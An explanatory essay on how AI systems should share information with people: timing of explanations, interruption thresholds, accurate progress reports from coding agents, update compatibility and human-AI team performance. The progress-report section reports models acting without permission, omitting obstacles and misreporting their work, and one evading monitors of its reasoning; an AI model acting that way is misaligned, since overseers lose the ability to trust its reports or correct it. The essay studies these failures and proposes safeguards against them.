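Researchers disagree about whether people can use explanations while they work, and the National Academies committee that described the dispute left it open. By the committee's account, some argue that users' mental models of systems that learn will keep going out of date, so people will depend more on a live display. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, takes the opposing view that people in demanding military operations are too busy to evaluate a system as it runs. They would have to learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand, or in a debriefing afterwards.

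The two sides are partly right about different information. No briefing can warn the developer that the agent is about to delete records this afternoon, and she doesn't need a live account of why it prefers one refund method to another. A reasonable rule is to sort information by when she can use it:

- **Before the work starts:** the goal, the plan, the steps that can't be undone, the actions that need permission and the system's known weaknesses.
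- **During the work:** anything that should change what the person does now, such as a blocked step, a departure from the plan or a request to take over.
- **Afterwards:** detailed reasons, rejected alternatives and the full record.

For the live messages, the system has to weigh the damage it might prevent against the cost of an interruption. Let *p* be the chance that the person would change what the system is about to do, *L* the loss this would avoid, and *c* the cost of interrupting. The system should interrupt if

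*pL* > *c*.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer would stop a step that could cause ten hours of repairs. Asking first saves an expected 12 minutes, so it is worth a five-minute interruption. But the agent estimates the probability and the repair time itself, and it will get both wrong if it has misunderstood the job. For steps that can't be undone, the builder should always require permission.

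A live message also has to arrive at the right moment. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) reports that spreading an explanation over a simulated rover's plan made the task less demanding and made people trust the rover more. When the researchers instead split an explanation at random and spread the parts evenly over the task, people did worse than when they heard everything at the start. Each version had only 30 participants, but the result suggests that the timing of short messages matters as well as their length.

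Wording can also make explanations take less attention to follow. In the drone study, each explanation paired an event with the action it caused, which kept explanations short and helped people tell the actions of several drones apart. The coding agent could do the same by writing "Refund test failed, so switched to the provider's older interface."

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a firefighting robot that proposes the next point it will drive to, explains why, and then drives there by itself. The firefighters get the reason while they can still object, and they don't have to steer it through smoke by camera. In a separate study of morally sensitive decisions, Verhagen found that people took on more moral responsibility when an agent explained the possible consequences.

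### Progress reports from coding agents

A developer who leaves an agent alone for hours will rely heavily on its description of what it did, and recent models have not always described their work accurately. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks, so greater skill evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate reports.

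OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

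So a fairly simple remedy helps with the problem, though a company that builds its own agent on the model has to write and test its own instructions. It also can't assume that the model's reasoning text will show what the report leaves out. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, the new model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning text. Mowshowitz also expects tests to become more misleading over time. If he is right, similar scores could hide a decline.

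A report on a long job should cover six things:

1. what the agent finished and what it didn't, compared with the original request;
2. every obstacle that affected the result, and what the agent did instead;
3. anything it changed that the user hadn't asked for;
4. what it tested, how, and what remains untested;
5. choices the user might have made differently, with a short reason for each;
6. what could still go wrong, and what the user has to decide.

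For the payment job, the report might read:

> Refunds are not ready. The file with the provider's test account was missing, so I ran the refund tests against a simulated account that approves everything. Card payments work, and all 212 payment tests pass. I also changed the order emails, because they named the old provider. I kept the old provider's code so you can switch back quickly. If the real account rejects refunds on older orders, customers will have to wait for a manual refund. I need either the account file or your decision on whether to launch without refunds.

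Without the second sentence, the agent could truthfully write "All refund tests pass", and the developer would then launch a shop that may not be able to refund anyone. The obstacle comes first because she may read only the first two lines.

The builder should have an ordinary program do some of this work. The program can take the changed files, test results and failed commands from the log and attach them to the report. It can also flag any failure that the report doesn't mention. Agents try many things that fail harmlessly, so the program should focus on steps that failed and never succeeded later. This catches a missing file, but the developer still needs the agent's reasons and her own judgement to tell whether the agent misunderstood the job.

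### Updates that break habits

People who work with a system for months learn where it fails. An update can make that knowledge wrong, even if it makes the system better. In an experiment reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people made repeated decisions with an AI's help and learned when to overrule it. An update that made the AI more accurate but moved its errors to different cases could lower the team's score.

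For example, suppose the email program from earlier labels 80 out of 100 emails correctly, and the employee has learned to recognise the other 20, which are mostly newsletters about sales. She labels those herself and accepts the rest, so all 100 end up right. An update then fixes 16 of the 20 errors but introduces 8 new ones, for instance by missing deadlines written as "5/12", so the program now gets 88 right. If the employee keeps her old habits, she still labels the same 20 emails herself and accepts the other 80, of which 8 are now wrong. Together they get 92 right instead of 100, even though the program has improved.

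Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as

(cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right).

Here it is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. They also suggest training the new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old version didn't make. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, so the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep the pattern of errors stable.

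The other option is to explain the change. A notice that the program is "now 10% more accurate" would make matters worse, because it encourages the employee to accept more labels without telling her about the new errors. She needs to know which of her beliefs are out of date:

> The program now labels most sales newsletters correctly. It has started to miss deadlines written as numbers, such as "5/12", so could you please check those?

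If she can recognise both kinds of email, she has to label only 12 herself instead of 20, and all 100 are labelled correctly again. To write such a notice, a builder can run both versions on the same past cases (past jobs, for a coding agent) and look for groups where the new version does worse. New errors belong at the top of the notice, since a user who doesn't hear about an improvement only does some unnecessary checking.

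Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, add that release notes can describe how old and varied a system's training data are. They recommend training people on real data from their own workplace, including cases the system handles badly. Demonstrations with polished data leave users to discover the system's limits on the job.

### What the person has to tell the system

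In Mercado's experiment, the agent's bad plans were wrong because it lacked information such as the commander's intentions. A better display helped operators reject those plans. Letting operators give the agent the missing information would have been more useful still, because it could then have produced a better plan.

Holder and colleagues call the two-way exchange of information *bi-directional transparency*, and note that far fewer studies have examined how users inform the system than the reverse. The user may know about goals, limits and recent events that the system can't observe. Systems are also worse than people at noticing, without being asked, that a partner needs information, so the builder has to decide when the system should offer it.

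Suppose the coding agent proposes switching off the old payment provider on Friday, and the developer clicks "no". The agent can't tell whether she objects to the day, the shutdown itself or the method. If she adds that the accounts team closes its books on Friday, the agent can propose Monday. It should then check its understanding: "No payment changes on the last Friday of the month. Is that right?" She may answer that the rule applies to every Friday. A system explaining itself to a person follows the same steps.

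The record of her objection should include who gave it, when and why, so that someone can remove the rule after the accounts team changes its schedule. Holder and colleagues stress that such feedback must also reach the system's designers. If a hundred developers correct the same assumption, the company should change the agent instead of letting each new user discover the problem.

Working with a system may teach people about it in ways that a display can't. Verhagen compared teams in which people and agents depended on each other to different degrees, and found initial evidence that joint actions lead to more accurate trust. A person who does half of a task sees directly whether the other half fits. People may lose this source of knowledge as systems become more autonomous. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, cites a warning that people may become less able to detect and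 respond to failures when their AI teammates act more independently.

### When the team beats its better member

Explaining the system's state during shared work makes sense only if the person adds something. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

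When people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 above the people's own level, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Combinations did worse at choosing between options than at creating something, where the average effect was positive but could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to any of these results.

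Simple arithmetic shows why people often make a better system worse. Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right in a share *a* of cases. A person overrules it in a share *r* of the cases where it is wrong and a share *d* of those where it is right. The team beats the AI alone only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *ad*.

Suppose the person corrects 40% of the AI's errors (*r*) and rejects 5% of its right answers (*d*). If the AI is right 80 times out of 100, the person corrects 8 errors and introduces 4, so the team gets 84 right. If the AI is right 90 times, the person corrects 4 errors and introduces 4.5, so the team gets 89.5 right, slightly fewer than the AI alone. An explanation that only persuades people to accept right advice reduces *d*. That can bring the team up to the AI's accuracy, but the team can't exceed it unless people also catch some errors.

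The average covers many kinds of explanation, including ones that nobody could use to check an answer, so it doesn't show that all explanations are useless. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and about nine-tenths of the results come from tasks that involve choosing between options. Few of the experiments resemble a six-hour job in which an agent writes code and a person reviews it.

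Newer studies mostly qualify this picture rather than overturn it. The Australian experiments found a real benefit from fuller displays, but it was mainly a lower *d*. The radiologists who read step-by-step explanations beat colleagues who worked without AI, which is easier than beating the better partner. The 2026 review likewise cites work in which people who corrected an AI's control policy did better, with less effort, than people who controlled everything manually.

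The larger change since 2023 is in the systems, which are becoming stronger than the people using them at more tasks. Vaccaro's results suggest that as this continues, asking a person to approve every step will more often do harm than good. The person still has an advantage where they know something the system doesn't. The developer probably can't improve much on the agent's code by reading all of it, but she knows when the accounts team closes its books and whether the shop can survive a week without refunds. An agent that explains its work well will direct her limited time to the decisions that depend on this knowledge.
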